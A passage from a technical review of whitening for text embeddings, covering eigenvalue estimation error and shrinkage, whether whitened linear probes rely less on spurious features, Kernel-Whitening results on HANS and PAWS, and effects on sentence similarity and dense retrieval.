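Whitening divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues, so errors in the smallest eigenvalues distort the result most. These eigenvalues are also easy to underestimate, because they correspond to the directions in which the sample varies least, and in a limited sample some directions vary little by chance.

Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, so that there is nothing to correct, the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from a large sample of roughly bell-shaped data range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of texts. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 texts, the range is 0.015 to 3.5. Whitening would then stretch one direction eightfold and shrink another by almost half, only because of sampling error. With 100,000 texts, the most that Ono and colleagues used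 per model, the range is 0.83 to 1.18, and the largest stretch is 10%.

If there are no more texts than dimensions, some estimated eigenvalues are zero and the division is impossible. Software can skip those directions. Holstege and colleagues find that whitening causes the most trouble when the number of texts is about equal to the number of dimensions. It then inflates some noise coordinates enormously, and a classifier fitted on the whitened embeddings uses them.

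A simple remedy is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue. Ono and colleagues add 0.001, so a direction with an estimated variance of 0.0001 grows by a factor of 30 instead of 100. The effect depends on the scale of the embeddings. If they have length one and 768 dimensions, the average eigenvalue is at most $1/768 \approx 0.0013$, so adding 0.001 weakens the whitening considerably. Ono and colleagues did not test other values.

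Shrinkage adapts to the scale by pulling all eigenvalues towards their average $\bar\lambda$:

$$\lambda_k'=(1-\alpha)\lambda_k+\alpha\bar\lambda$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the eigenvalues 9 and 1 in the example become 7 and 3, and the cosine after whitening is 0.26 instead of −0.38. At $\alpha=1$, whitening scales all directions equally and the cosine returns to 0.60, so shrinkage also controls the strength of whitening. Users can fix $\alpha$ in advance, as *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) does for detecting defects in industrial products, or compute it from the data with a formula such as Ledoit and Wolf's.

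Holstege and colleagues use a later method by Ledoit and Wolf, which keeps the estimated eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue by a different amount. When there are few texts per dimension, the estimated eigenvectors are also inaccurate. *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime* (2025) derives a correction for both errors, but only for data made up of round clusters.

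Another option is to set a minimum eigenvalue. *White Aggregation and Restoration for Few-shot 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2025) sets it at the median eigenvalue times $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, the upper end of the range that chance alone would produce, so the minimum is higher for smaller samples. This is a drastic choice for embeddings because it scales more than half the directions by the same factor, which leaves their original proportions unchanged.

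### Variance and meaning

These remedies make the estimated variances more accurate, but even exact variances do not show which directions matter for a task. Whitening shrinks directions with high variance and enlarges those with low variance, whether they carry meaning or noise.

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the size of this shift in models that embed images and captions. In one model's captions, the 67 leading directions out of 768 made up 69% of the average squared length before whitening and 9% afterwards, because 67 is 9% of 768. Their results show that the remaining directions carry information, although the paper describes them as ones the encoder treats as noise. In one image test, the low-variance part of the whitened embedding distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.90, while the leading part reached 0.41,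 which is worse than guessing.

High-variance directions can also be noise or signal. When Parupudi removed the ten highest-variance directions, cosine similarities agreed better with the datasets' similarity labels for all nine encoders with strongly concentrated variance. For the other ten encoders, agreement fell slightly on average.

Concentrated variance may even reflect what a task needs. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, measured this concentration in models that take an instruction along with the text. Their measure, IsoScore, is 1 when variance is equal in all directions and near 0 when a few directions hold most of it. For gte-Qwen2, the score was 0.078 with instructions for search queries and 0.005 with instructions for classification. Yet keeping only 8 of this model's 3,584 dimensions reduced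 its classification accuracy very little.

In the burn passages from the beginning, one dimension held helpfulness as ±1 and the other held polish, the spurious feature, as ±5. Before whitening, a helpful, polished passage has a cosine of 0.92 with an unhelpful, polished one and −0.92 with a helpful, plain one. After whitening, both cosines are 0. Polish now affects the cosine as much as helpfulness does, and a linear classifier could still predict polish from the embeddings without error.

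The formula with $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the same result whatever the original scales of the two features. Suppose helpfulness had taken the values +5 and −5, and polish +1 and −1. The two helpful passages would then have had a cosine of 0.92 in the original embeddings, and whitening would also have reduced that to 0.

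## Does whitening make classifiers rely less on spurious features?

A linear probe can compensate for whitening by changing its weights. If it scores each text by a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, with weights $w$, then the weights $v=\Lambda^{1/2}U^\top w$ give the same scores after whitening, apart from a constant that the probe can add back. If training only fitted the scores to the labels, and only one set of weights fitted best, whitening would not change any predictions.

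However, training nearly always includes a penalty on large weights, and whitening changes which weights are large. Holstege and colleagues base their argument for whitening on this penalty and on a similar tendency toward small weights that exists even without it.

### The cost of a direction

The usual penalty is a constant times $\|w\|^2$, the sum of the squared weights. Without a penalty, a similar preference appears when some linear classifier can get every training example right. Many other classifiers then can too, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves towards one of them, the maximum-margin classifier. It solves

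$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every example } i$$

where $x_i$ is an embedding minus the average and $y_i$ is its label, +1 or −1. The product $y_i\,w^\top x_i$ is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Written in terms of the whitened weights, the quantity to minimise is

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is again the variance along direction $k$, and the size of $v_k$ is the standard deviation of that direction's contribution to the scores. For the same influence on the scores, a direction with variance 25 adds 1/25 as much to the penalty as a direction with variance 1. Both the penalty and the maximum-margin rule therefore favour high-variance directions.

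On whitened embeddings the penalty is $\sum_k v_k^2$, which weights all directions equally. If spurious features tend to lie in high-variance directions, whitening should make a probe rely on them less, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### A simulated example

Holstege and colleagues first test this in the simulation mentioned earlier. As in the burn passages, its 1,000 training examples have a correlation of 0.8 between polish and the label, and polish has a scale of 5. The causal feature is now the label plus noise of variance 0.01, and the spurious feature has noise of the same variance before scaling. The data also contains many features that are pure noise, 1,998 in one version.

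A rough calculation shows why an ordinary probe goes wrong here. If it uses only helpfulness, it needs a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1, so the sum of its squared weights is 1. If it uses weights of 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.1 on polish, each contributes half the margin, and the sum is only 0.26. The 900 passages where the two agree still have a margin of 1, but in the 100 exceptions the two contributions cancel and the score is zero.

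The probe can use the noise features to correct each exception separately. Each passage's noise values form a vector of length about 20, nearly at right angles to the others, so raising one margin by 1 adds about $(1/20)^2=0.0025$ to the squared norm of the probe's weights. Correcting 100 exceptions adds 0.25, which brings the total to 0.51, about half the squared norm needed with helpfulness alone. The probe has then memorised the training exceptions, and it does no better than chance on new ones.

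Whitening removes the advantage that polish has over other features. In the simulations, whitening gives nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there are fewer noise features than examples. When there are more, worst-group accuracy is still much higher than with the ordinary probe.

For the second case, Holstege and colleagues also prove what the weights converge to as the data grows. When features outnumber examples, the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data is a least-squares fit that gives every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1. The weights on the causal and the spurious feature approach

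$$\begin{pmatrix}w_c\\w_s\end{pmatrix}=\Sigma^{-1}\beta=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&4\\4&25.25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.973\\0.004\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the two features and $\beta$ contains their covariances with the label. Since polish takes values around ±5, it contributes only about 0.02 to a score, compared with 0.97 from helpfulness.

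### When the causal feature is noisy

The causal feature in this simulation is almost a copy of the label. In real embeddings, it is probably harder to detect whether a passage helps than whether it is polished. Suppose the noise in the causal feature has variance 1 and the spurious feature has scale 1, with everything else unchanged. The same formula then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\0.8&1.01\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.27\\0.58\end{pmatrix}$$

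and the spurious feature dominates. A least-squares fit gives more weight to features that predict the training labels well. Polish alone is now right on 90% of the training passages, while the noisy helpfulness feature alone is right on only 84%.

With a very strong penalty, a probe in this example has weights proportional to $\beta$ if trained on the original embeddings and to $\Sigma^{-1}\beta$ if trained on whitened ones. The table shows how often each probe would be right on new passages where polish and helpfulness disagree, leaving out the noise features.

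| Causal feature | Scale of spurious feature | Original embeddings | Whitened embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise (noise variance 0.01) | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Noisy (noise variance 1) | 5 | 0% | 13% |
| Noisy (noise variance 1) | 1 | 58% | 13% |

In the last row, whitening does harm. The causal feature has the larger variance there, so the ordinary penalty favours it, and whitening removes this advantage. The two 13% figures are the same because a feature's original scale doesn't affect a whitened probe. The probe still depends on how well the feature predicts the training labels, and a spurious feature by definition predicts them well.

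Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes high-variance features are spurious. They also acknowledge that probes can rely on spurious features for other reasons.

### Results on images and text

They tested whitening on two image benchmarks and one text benchmark. In Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the classifier has to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the data than among the men. In MultiNLI, the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word in the hypothesis.

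For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a network on the biased training data, computed its final-layer embeddings and fitted a penalized probe to them. They chose the penalty strength by validation accuracy, without using labels for the spurious attribute.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 over standardisation. It also improved it on CelebA, and average accuracy over all groups rose on both image benchmarks. On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference.

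The probe on MultiNLI did change. To measure how far a probe relies on high-variance directions, Holstege and colleagues use the ratio

$$\frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{w^\top w}$$

which is the average variance of the directions the probe uses, weighted by how much it uses them. Whitening lowered this ratio on all three benchmarks. On MultiNLI, the probe therefore moved to lower-variance directions as intended, but did about as well on the worst group as before. Negation may not lie in the high-variance directions, or, as Holstege and colleagues suggest, the classifier may need it to judge entailment.

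Another possible reason is that negation is rare. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis, so a probe gains little overall from relying on it, even though 76% of those pairs are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background predicts the label for nearly every image.

Holstege and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks, using a vision transformer for the images and DeBERTa-v3-base for the text. The results were similar, except that standardisation now did about as well as whitening on CelebA. On MultiNLI, replacing BERT with DeBERTa raised worst-group accuracy substantially, while whitening again had no clear effect. Each comparison used only three training runs, and DeBERTa-v3 dates from 2021. None of the experiments used embeddings from a model with billions of parameters or from a general-purpose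 embedding model that had not been fine-tuned on the task.

Adding whitening to existing corrections also did not help on MultiNLI. One correction, Deep Feature Reweighting, fits the probe on a sample with the same number of examples from each group. Whitening significantly improved it on Waterbirds but not on MultiNLI. Another, NeuronTune, removes dimensions that tend to have large values when the network makes mistakes. Whitening lowered its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

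### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Whitening can also make a text classifier worse at its ordinary task. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) compared linear classifiers on original and whitened embeddings from eight models. Accuracy fell in 55 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. The average drop was 3.2 points for BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and 15.2 points for LLaMA, which has 4,096.

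Errors in the small eigenvalues probably explain part of these losses. Whitening distorts embeddings most when there are about as many texts as dimensions. LLaMA lost almost 30 points on each of two datasets with 3,777 and 5,956 texts, which is not far from its number of dimensions, but only 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with at least 8,500 texts. Unlike Forooghi and colleagues, Holstege and colleagues correct the eigenvalues for this, which may be one reason why they see no comparable damage.

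These tests do not measure reliance on spurious features, because the test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts. A classifier that stopped using a spurious feature could lose accuracy on such a test and still be more accurate on other datasets. But a loss of 30 points is too large to plausibly explain this way.

### Whitening during fine-tuning

An older method gave better results on text. *Kernel-Whitening* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2022) transformed BERT's sentence vectors at every step of fine-tuning, so the encoder could adapt to the transformation. The study used MultiNLI for training too, but looked at word overlap instead of negation. The more words the two sentences share, the more likely the training label is entailment.

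Their main test was HANS, a dataset in which the hypothesis consists of words from the premise but often does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". A classifier that always answers "entailment" when the words match scores 50%.

The method has two steps, and the first addresses a limitation of ordinary whitening, which removes only linear relations between dimensions. If $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, its covariance with $x^2$ is zero, although $x$ completely determines $x^2$. Gao and colleagues therefore replace each sentence vector with its similarities to a set of reference vectors $s_1,\dots,s_m$:

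$$\phi(x)=\big(k(x,s_1),\dots,k(x,s_m)\big)\,G^{-1/2},\qquad k(x,s)=e^{-\|x-s\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The kernel $k$ is near 1 for vectors that are close together and near 0 for distant ones, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. $G$ holds the similarities among the reference vectors. Multiplying by $G^{-1/2}$ makes the dot product of two new vectors approximate the kernel similarity of the old ones. Each new dimension is a nonlinear function of the old embedding, so removing linear relations between the new dimensions also removes some nonlinear relations between the old ones. The reference set contains the 32 sentences of the current batch and a stored set of vectors. The method updates the stored vectors after every batch so that the reference set also reflects earlier data.

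The second step multiplies the loss of each sentence in the batch by a weight, and the weights are chosen to make the covariances between the new dimensions as small as possible. In the burn data, polish and helpfulness agree in 900 passages and disagree in 100. Weights of 5/9 for the first group and 5 for the second would bring the covariance to zero, and training would proceed as if all four combinations were equally common.

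Whitening alone cannot make a classifier rely less on spurious features, because polish and helpfulness still agree in 90% of the training passages however the embeddings are transformed. Finding good weights is also harder in practice, because the method does not know which dimensions are spurious, and a batch of 32 such passages would contain only about three where polish and helpfulness disagree.

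Gao and colleagues also tested ordinary whitening during fine-tuning, keeping either 64 or 384 dimensions with each method. All figures are percent accuracy.

| Model | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.1 | 55.2 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Whitening, 64 dimensions | 69.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 | 34.7 |
| Whitening, 384 dimensions | 70.4 | 65.9 | 75.3 | 41.3 |
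| Kernel-Whitening, 64 dimensions | 70.1 | 65.1 | 91.2 | 32.4 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 384 dimensions | 70.9 | 66.2 | 72.7 | 43.2 |

FEVER-Symmetric tests fact-checking on claims whose wording no longer gives away the answer. On this test and on HANS, ordinary whitening produces nearly all of the improvement, so the kernel and the sample weights add little. Accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, falling from 84.3% to 83.9% with 384-dimensional Kernel-Whitening.

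However, sample weights can achieve a similar improvement without whitening. *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included several of the same researchers, combined such weights with a different nonlinear transformation. HANS accuracy was 70.3% with this step and 63.2% without it.

### Better judgement or a different default answer?

PAWS consists of question pairs that share most of their words, and the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. BERT, trained on ordinary pairs of Quora questions, labels almost every PAWS pair a duplicate. The 384-dimensional version of Kernel-Whitening raises accuracy on non-duplicates by 33.4 points but lowers accuracy on duplicates by 24.2.

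Much of this change could come from answering "duplicate" less often, without getting better at telling which pairs are duplicates. A classifier that answered at random would average 50% over the two columns, however often it answered "duplicate". BERT averages 53.4%, and the 384-dimensional Kernel-Whitening averages 58.0%. The 64-dimensional version does better, at 61.8%, because it keeps most of the accuracy on duplicates.

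*PAWS* (2019) reports that 31.3% of the full set of these pairs are duplicates. With that proportion, the 384-dimensional version would get about 52% of all pairs right, below the 69% that a program would get by always answering "not duplicate".

Other corrections involve the same trade-off. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested product-of-experts. During training, this method combines the main model's predictions with those of a second model that sees only word overlap, so that the main model learns what overlap cannot explain. The method reached 49.9% on non-duplicates and 71.0% on duplicates. They also found that word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs. Their overlap model was right and highly confident on 53% of the pairs, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. A classifier therefore has relatively few training pairs from which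 to learn what to do when overlap is misleading.

The improvement on HANS is harder to explain by a change in the default answer. Entailed and non-entailed pairs are equally common there, so switching some answers from "entailment" to "not entailment" at random would not help. To reach 70.9%, the classifier must have become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

### How reliable are the HANS results?

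Accuracy on HANS varies considerably between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs in which the two sentences share all their words in a different order and the first does not entail the second.

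Overall HANS accuracy varies less because it averages over several kinds of sentence pair. *Guide the Learner* (2023) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.8 points between runs for four debiasing methods. With that much variation, the 0.5-point difference between ordinary whitening and Kernel-Whitening could easily be chance, even though Gao and colleagues averaged over four runs. The improvement of almost 10 points over BERT is unlikely to be.

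However, that improvement is measured against BERT scores that Gao and colleagues took from an earlier paper. They mark their own runs with an asterisk, and the BERT row has none. Its scores on HANS and PAWS match those that Utama and colleagues had published two years earlier, using a different learning rate. Other teams' results for plain BERT on HANS include 54.4% in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) and 62.4% in *DBR* (2025). All four whitened models score at least 7 points above 62.4%, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The published results include no control that reduces BERT's 768 dimensions to 64 or 384 without whitening them, so some of the improvement may come from that reduction.

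There seems to be no independent replication of Kernel-Whitening's results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, include the method in their comparison but copy its published scores. From the PAWS figures they calculate an F1 score, which combines how many duplicates a model finds with how often its "duplicate" answers are right. Kernel-Whitening scores 45.2 and plain BERT 44.0, a much smaller gap than the one in accuracy on non-duplicates. *DBR*, which came out three years after Kernel-Whitening, omits it from its main comparison.

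### Why do the two studies disagree?

Both studies fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, but one found no significant benefit from whitening and the other found a large one. One difference is that the first study tested negation words and the second tested word overlap. Every pair of sentences has some degree of overlap, so overlap can affect all of BERT's predictions, whereas few hypotheses contain a negation word. Overlap may also account for more of the variance in the embeddings, which would make whitening more effective against it, but neither study measured this.

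The studies also whitened at different stages. Holstege and colleagues whitened the embeddings after BERT had been trained on the biased data, so their probe could only reweight features that BERT had already learned. If BERT learned little about who did what to whom because overlap was usually enough to predict the label, the probe cannot recover that information. Gao and colleagues whitened during fine-tuning, when the encoder can still learn different features. Holstege and colleagues' theoretical argument applies only to the probe, so it does not explain the improvement that Gao and colleagues found.

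Finally, the tests use different kinds of sentences. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI is measured on sentences like those in the training data, for the rarer combinations of label and negation. HANS uses short, artificial sentences in which word overlap is always high, so a classifier that relies on overlap gets nearly all the non-entailed pairs wrong. A method that reduces this reliance can therefore improve accuracy much more on HANS than on MultiNLI.

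Neither paper reports results on the other's test. Fitting a probe on whitened embeddings from a finished BERT and testing it on HANS would show how much the effect depends on the stage of training at which whitening is applied, since the spurious feature and the test would be the same as in Kernel-Whitening. The results of Holstege and colleagues are more relevant to someone who cannot fine-tune their embedding model, and they show a clear benefit only for images.

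## Does whitening improve search and similarity, and does it carry over to new collections?

A probe can learn new weights that undo whitening, but a retriever compares embeddings directly, so any change in the cosines may change the ranking. Researchers first measured the effect on semantic textual similarity, a simpler task in which annotators rate how similar two sentences are from 0 to 5. A model does well if the cosines of its sentence embeddings put the pairs in the same order as the annotators' ratings, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation times 100.

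### Sentence similarity

Early work started from BERT after pretraining but before any training on comparing sentences. On STS-B, a standard dataset for sentence similarity, averaging BERT's token vectors scored 47.3, while averaging GloVe's fixed word vectors scored 58.0. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that BERT's pretraining compares the vector of a context with the vectors of words, but never the vectors of two contexts, so nothing in pretraining directly makes the cosine between two sentence vectors meaningful. The paper also found that a word's vector depends on how common the word is. The vectors of the 100 most frequent words have an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group measured.

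BERT-flow corrects the embeddings with a normalizing flow, a neural network with an exact inverse. Training adjusts the flow until its outputs for a set of sentence embeddings look like a sample from a round, bell-shaped distribution. Whitening can only shift, rotate and stretch the embeddings, whereas a flow can also bend the space. Like whitening, a flow needs sentences but no ratings and leaves BERT itself unchanged.

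A few months later, *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reported similar results with plain whitening. The table gives averages over seven datasets. "Other sentences" are the sentences from two inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI.

| Method | Original BERT | Fitted on other sentences | Fitted on the test datasets' sentences |
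|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-flow | 63.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| BERT-whitening | 63.7 | 67.6 | 69.2 |

When fitted on sentences from elsewhere, whitening keeps 3.9 of its 5.5 points of improvement, while the flow keeps only 1.7 of 5.9. The flow has far more parameters, so it may fit those sentences more closely. On STS-B, the flow fitted on other sentences scored 58.6, slightly below the original BERT's 59.0. The last column is somewhat optimistic for search, because a search engine can fit a transformation on its own documents but not on future queries.

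Scores did not always improve. On SICK-R, whitening fitted on the dataset's own sentences lowered the score from 63.8 to 60.6. A review, *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), also cites a team that found BERT-flow worse than plain averaging when they compared the vectors by distance instead of cosine.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, tested whitening on four models. The average rose from 63.0 to 67.8 for BERT, from 59.5 to 67.7 for RoBERTa and from 64.1 to 68.3 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but only from 71.6 to 71.7 for LaBSE. LaBSE was the only one of the four already trained to compare sentences, by placing translations of the same sentence close together. Su and colleagues found a similar difference on STS-B. When they fitted the whitening on the same sentences, it added 9.2 points for the original BERT and 1.0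 for SBERT, a BERT model fine-tuned on sentence pairs.

Whitening also mattered less than how the token vectors were combined. Huang and colleagues raised the score from 33.5 to 63.0 by averaging all tokens in the first and last layers instead of using BERT's special start token. Whitening then added 4.8 points.

### Two retrievers on three collections

In *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2022) applied whitening and flows to search. They fine-tuned BERT as two kinds of retriever. RepBERT adds up a text's token vectors to get one embedding, while ColBERT keeps all the token vectors and adds up cosines between the query's vectors and the document's. They simplified both models, leaving out ColBERT's final layer, which reduces the number of dimensions, and using the cosine instead of the dot product in RepBERT.

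They trained each retriever separately on MS MARCO (372,000 training examples), the news collection Robust04 (7,500) and the web collection ClueWeb09b (4,500). They then fitted whitening and two flows, NICE and Glow, to each trained retriever's vectors. The table shows NDCG@10 when training and test data come from the same collection.

| Collection | ColBERT | Whitened | With Glow | RepBERT | Whitened |
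|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.638 | 0.330 | 0.406 |
| Robust04 | 0.402 | 0.423 | 0.412 | 0.344 | 0.347 |
| ClueWeb09b | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.300 | 0.193 | 0.219 |

Whitening does about as well as Glow, although it is much simpler and needs no training. NICE was less reliable and lowered RepBERT's scores on Robust04 and ClueWeb09b.

ColBERT has no single embedding for a text, so whitening has to transform every token vector. With RepBERT, Jung and colleagues could whiten either the finished embedding, as in the table, or the token vectors before adding them up. Whitening the tokens gave better results on Robust04 (0.373) and ClueWeb09b (0.237), but worse results on MS MARCO (0.388). They suggest this is related to query length, because people search the first two collections with a few keywords and MS MARCO with whole sentences. An index that stores one vector per document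 doesn't contain the token vectors, so its owner would have to encode the collection again to whiten them.

All these tests involve re-ranking, in which the retriever only reorders a list of candidate documents. They do not show whether whitening helps a retriever find relevant documents among millions.

### Testing on another collection

Jung and colleagues also tested each retriever on the two collections it had not been trained on. They computed the mean and covariance for whitening from the training set of the source collection, the one used to train the retriever, and trained the flows on that collection too. Neither the retriever nor the correction was fitted to the test collection, so the experiment tested whether both carry over.

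| Trained on | Tested on | RepBERT | Whitened | ColBERT, gain from Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Robust04 | 0.216 | 0.300 | 25.0% |
| MS MARCO | ClueWeb09b | 0.159 | 0.207 | 3.7% |
| Robust04 | MS MARCO | 0.331 | 0.352 | 9.4% |
| Robust04 | ClueWeb09b | 0.162 | 0.183 | 10.6% |
| ClueWeb09b | MS MARCO | 0.347 | 0.372 | 4.3% |
| ClueWeb09b | Robust04 | 0.289 | 0.309 | 12.8% |

Every score improved, but each comparison used only three training runs, and only two of the six gains for whitened RepBERT are statistically significant. ColBERT's largest gain, from 0.343 to 0.429, was for the model trained on MS MARCO and tested on Robust04. Whitening raised the same model's score to 0.412.

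The correction itself carried over well to Robust04, where whitening with MS MARCO's statistics lowered the mean cosine of ColBERT's vectors from 0.248 to 0.022. The offset that the vectors share therefore seems to come mostly from the model rather than the collection.

Jung and colleagues had expected evenly spread embeddings to overfit less to the training collection. If whitening and flows worked mainly in this way, they should help a retriever more on a collection it was not trained on. The fairest comparison keeps the test collection fixed and varies the training collection. On Robust04, as expected, Glow added more to the ColBERT trained on MS MARCO (0.086) than to the one trained on Robust04 itself (0.010). On MS MARCO, the pattern reversed, and Glow added only 0.019 to the ColBERT trained on ClueWeb09b but 0.048 to the one trained on MS MARCO. Whitened RepBERT shows the same reversal.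 Making the embeddings more even helped nearly everywhere in this study, but the results do not consistently suggest that it helped by making the retrievers rely less on peculiarities of their training data.

They also stress that a corrected ColBERT model trained on MS MARCO scored 0.429, while an uncorrected one trained on Robust04 itself scored 0.402. But the MS MARCO model had about 50 times as many training examples, and whitening raises the Robust04 model's score to 0.423, which nearly closes the gap.

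### Models trained to compare texts

The retrievers in that study are small and old. The results are less favourable for models whose developers trained them extensively to compare texts. Forooghi and colleagues tried five variants of whitening: PCA, ZCA, Cholesky, and versions of PCA and ZCA that use the correlations between dimensions instead of the covariances. Nearly all their classifiers lost accuracy, and this pattern held for all five variants and for logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests. With embeddings from OpenAI, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.3%.

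Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening's effect on sentence similarity depended on the model. It improved results for BERT and LLaMA but not for AnglE-BERT or AnglE-LLaMA, which are versions of such models fine-tuned for sentence similarity. It also did not help SimCSE, and it made results for OpenAI's embeddings worse. The models have the same number of dimensions before and after AnglE fine-tuning, so the difference probably comes from the training. Forooghi and colleagues suspect that whitening helps only models that have not been fine-tuned.

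*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) shows the same pattern in a comparison of nine settings on five current embedding models, using MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark. Full whitening lowered the average score of all five, by 5.18 points for e5-large-instruct. That model also has the largest offset, with an average vector of length 0.85, which corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.72 between pairs of embeddings. Removing a single direction worked better, adding 0.6 to 0.9 points for the two models with the largest offsets and 0.2 to 0.3 for a third. The benchmark average combines several kinds of task, so it doesn't show the effect on search alone.

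By contrast, whitening still helps models that were not trained to produce embeddings. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) reports that a correction of this kind substantially improves language models that process text and images and have had no retrieval training. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026), whitening raised a Qwen model's benchmark average by 5.9%, to 53.0. Its retrieval score was still only 32.9, which suggests that the model had little or no contrastive training.

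### Why training changes the effect

The usual explanation is that contrastive training already spreads the embeddings out. The loss pushes each query away from its negatives, and if all the embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction, the model could not tell a positive from a negative. Tsukagoshi and Sasano provide some support for this using IsoScore, which is higher when embeddings are spread more evenly. Averaged embeddings from BERT-large score 0.10. SimCSE, which started from the same model, scores 0.16, and E5-large scores 0.20.

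But this doesn't hold for embedding models built on large language models. E5-mistral scores 0.08 for evenness with its query instruction and 0.03 with its passage instruction, both lower than the score for averaged BERT embeddings. If evenness were the whole explanation, whitening should help such models considerably, but AnglE-LLaMA, which is also built on a large language model, did not benefit.

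A better explanation may be that contrastive training makes the variances meaningful. The loss depends directly on the similarities between embeddings, so if a direction helps to tell positives from negatives, training can increase the variance along it. Whitening then discards this learned weighting of directions. In an untrained model, the variances are a by-product of word prediction, so weighting all directions equally may well help. Evenness is not enough for good embeddings, since whitening raised LLaMA 2 from almost 0 to almost 1 on the same measure, while its average classification accuracy fell by 15 points.

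This explanation has to account for the retrievers of Jung and colleagues, which whitening improved even though they had been trained on relevance labels. Their fine-tuning was fairly light, with batches of 16 examples, and a few dimensions of RepBERT's embeddings still had extreme values afterwards. Training may not have corrected these dimensions. Consistent with this, *Isotropy Matters* (2024) finds that in code search, contrastive fine-tuning hardly changed how evenly the embeddings spread, and whitening improved the fine-tuned models too.

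That study softened the whitening by adding a constant to the eigenvalues. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does the same because full whitening amplified directions that may contain mostly noise. For a trained model, the softened form is safer because it keeps more of the original differences in variance between directions.

Whitening is more complicated for search than for sentence similarity because queries and passages can have quite different covariances, as the two scores for E5-mistral suggest. A single whitening transformation fitted on both leaves neither group exactly white, and one fitted on passages alone may distort the queries.

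### Whitening during contrastive training

Developers can also build whitening into contrastive training, so that the encoder adapts to it. *WhitenedCSE* (Zhuo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds whitening to SimCSE, a contrastive method that learns from unlabelled sentences. SimCSE encodes each sentence twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and treats the two results as a positive pair.

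| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SimCSE | 76.25 |
| PCA whitening | 68.55 |
| ZCA whitening | 72.11 |
| Whitening in groups | 77.47 |
| Whitening in shuffled groups | 78.78 |

Ordinary whitening made the results worse. Zhuo and colleagues blame the small batches, because 64 sentences are far too few to estimate the covariances of 768 dimensions, even with running averages over earlier batches. PCA and ZCA whitening would give identical cosines on a fixed set of finished embeddings, so the 3.6-point gap between them probably arises because the estimates change from batch to batch, or because a further layer of the network processes the whitened values.

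Whitening the dimensions in groups makes estimation much easier. The best version uses 384 groups of two dimensions each, so it removes only a tiny share of the correlations at a time. Shuffling the dimensions before grouping them gives a slightly different embedding each time, and Zhuo and colleagues use these embeddings as additional positives.

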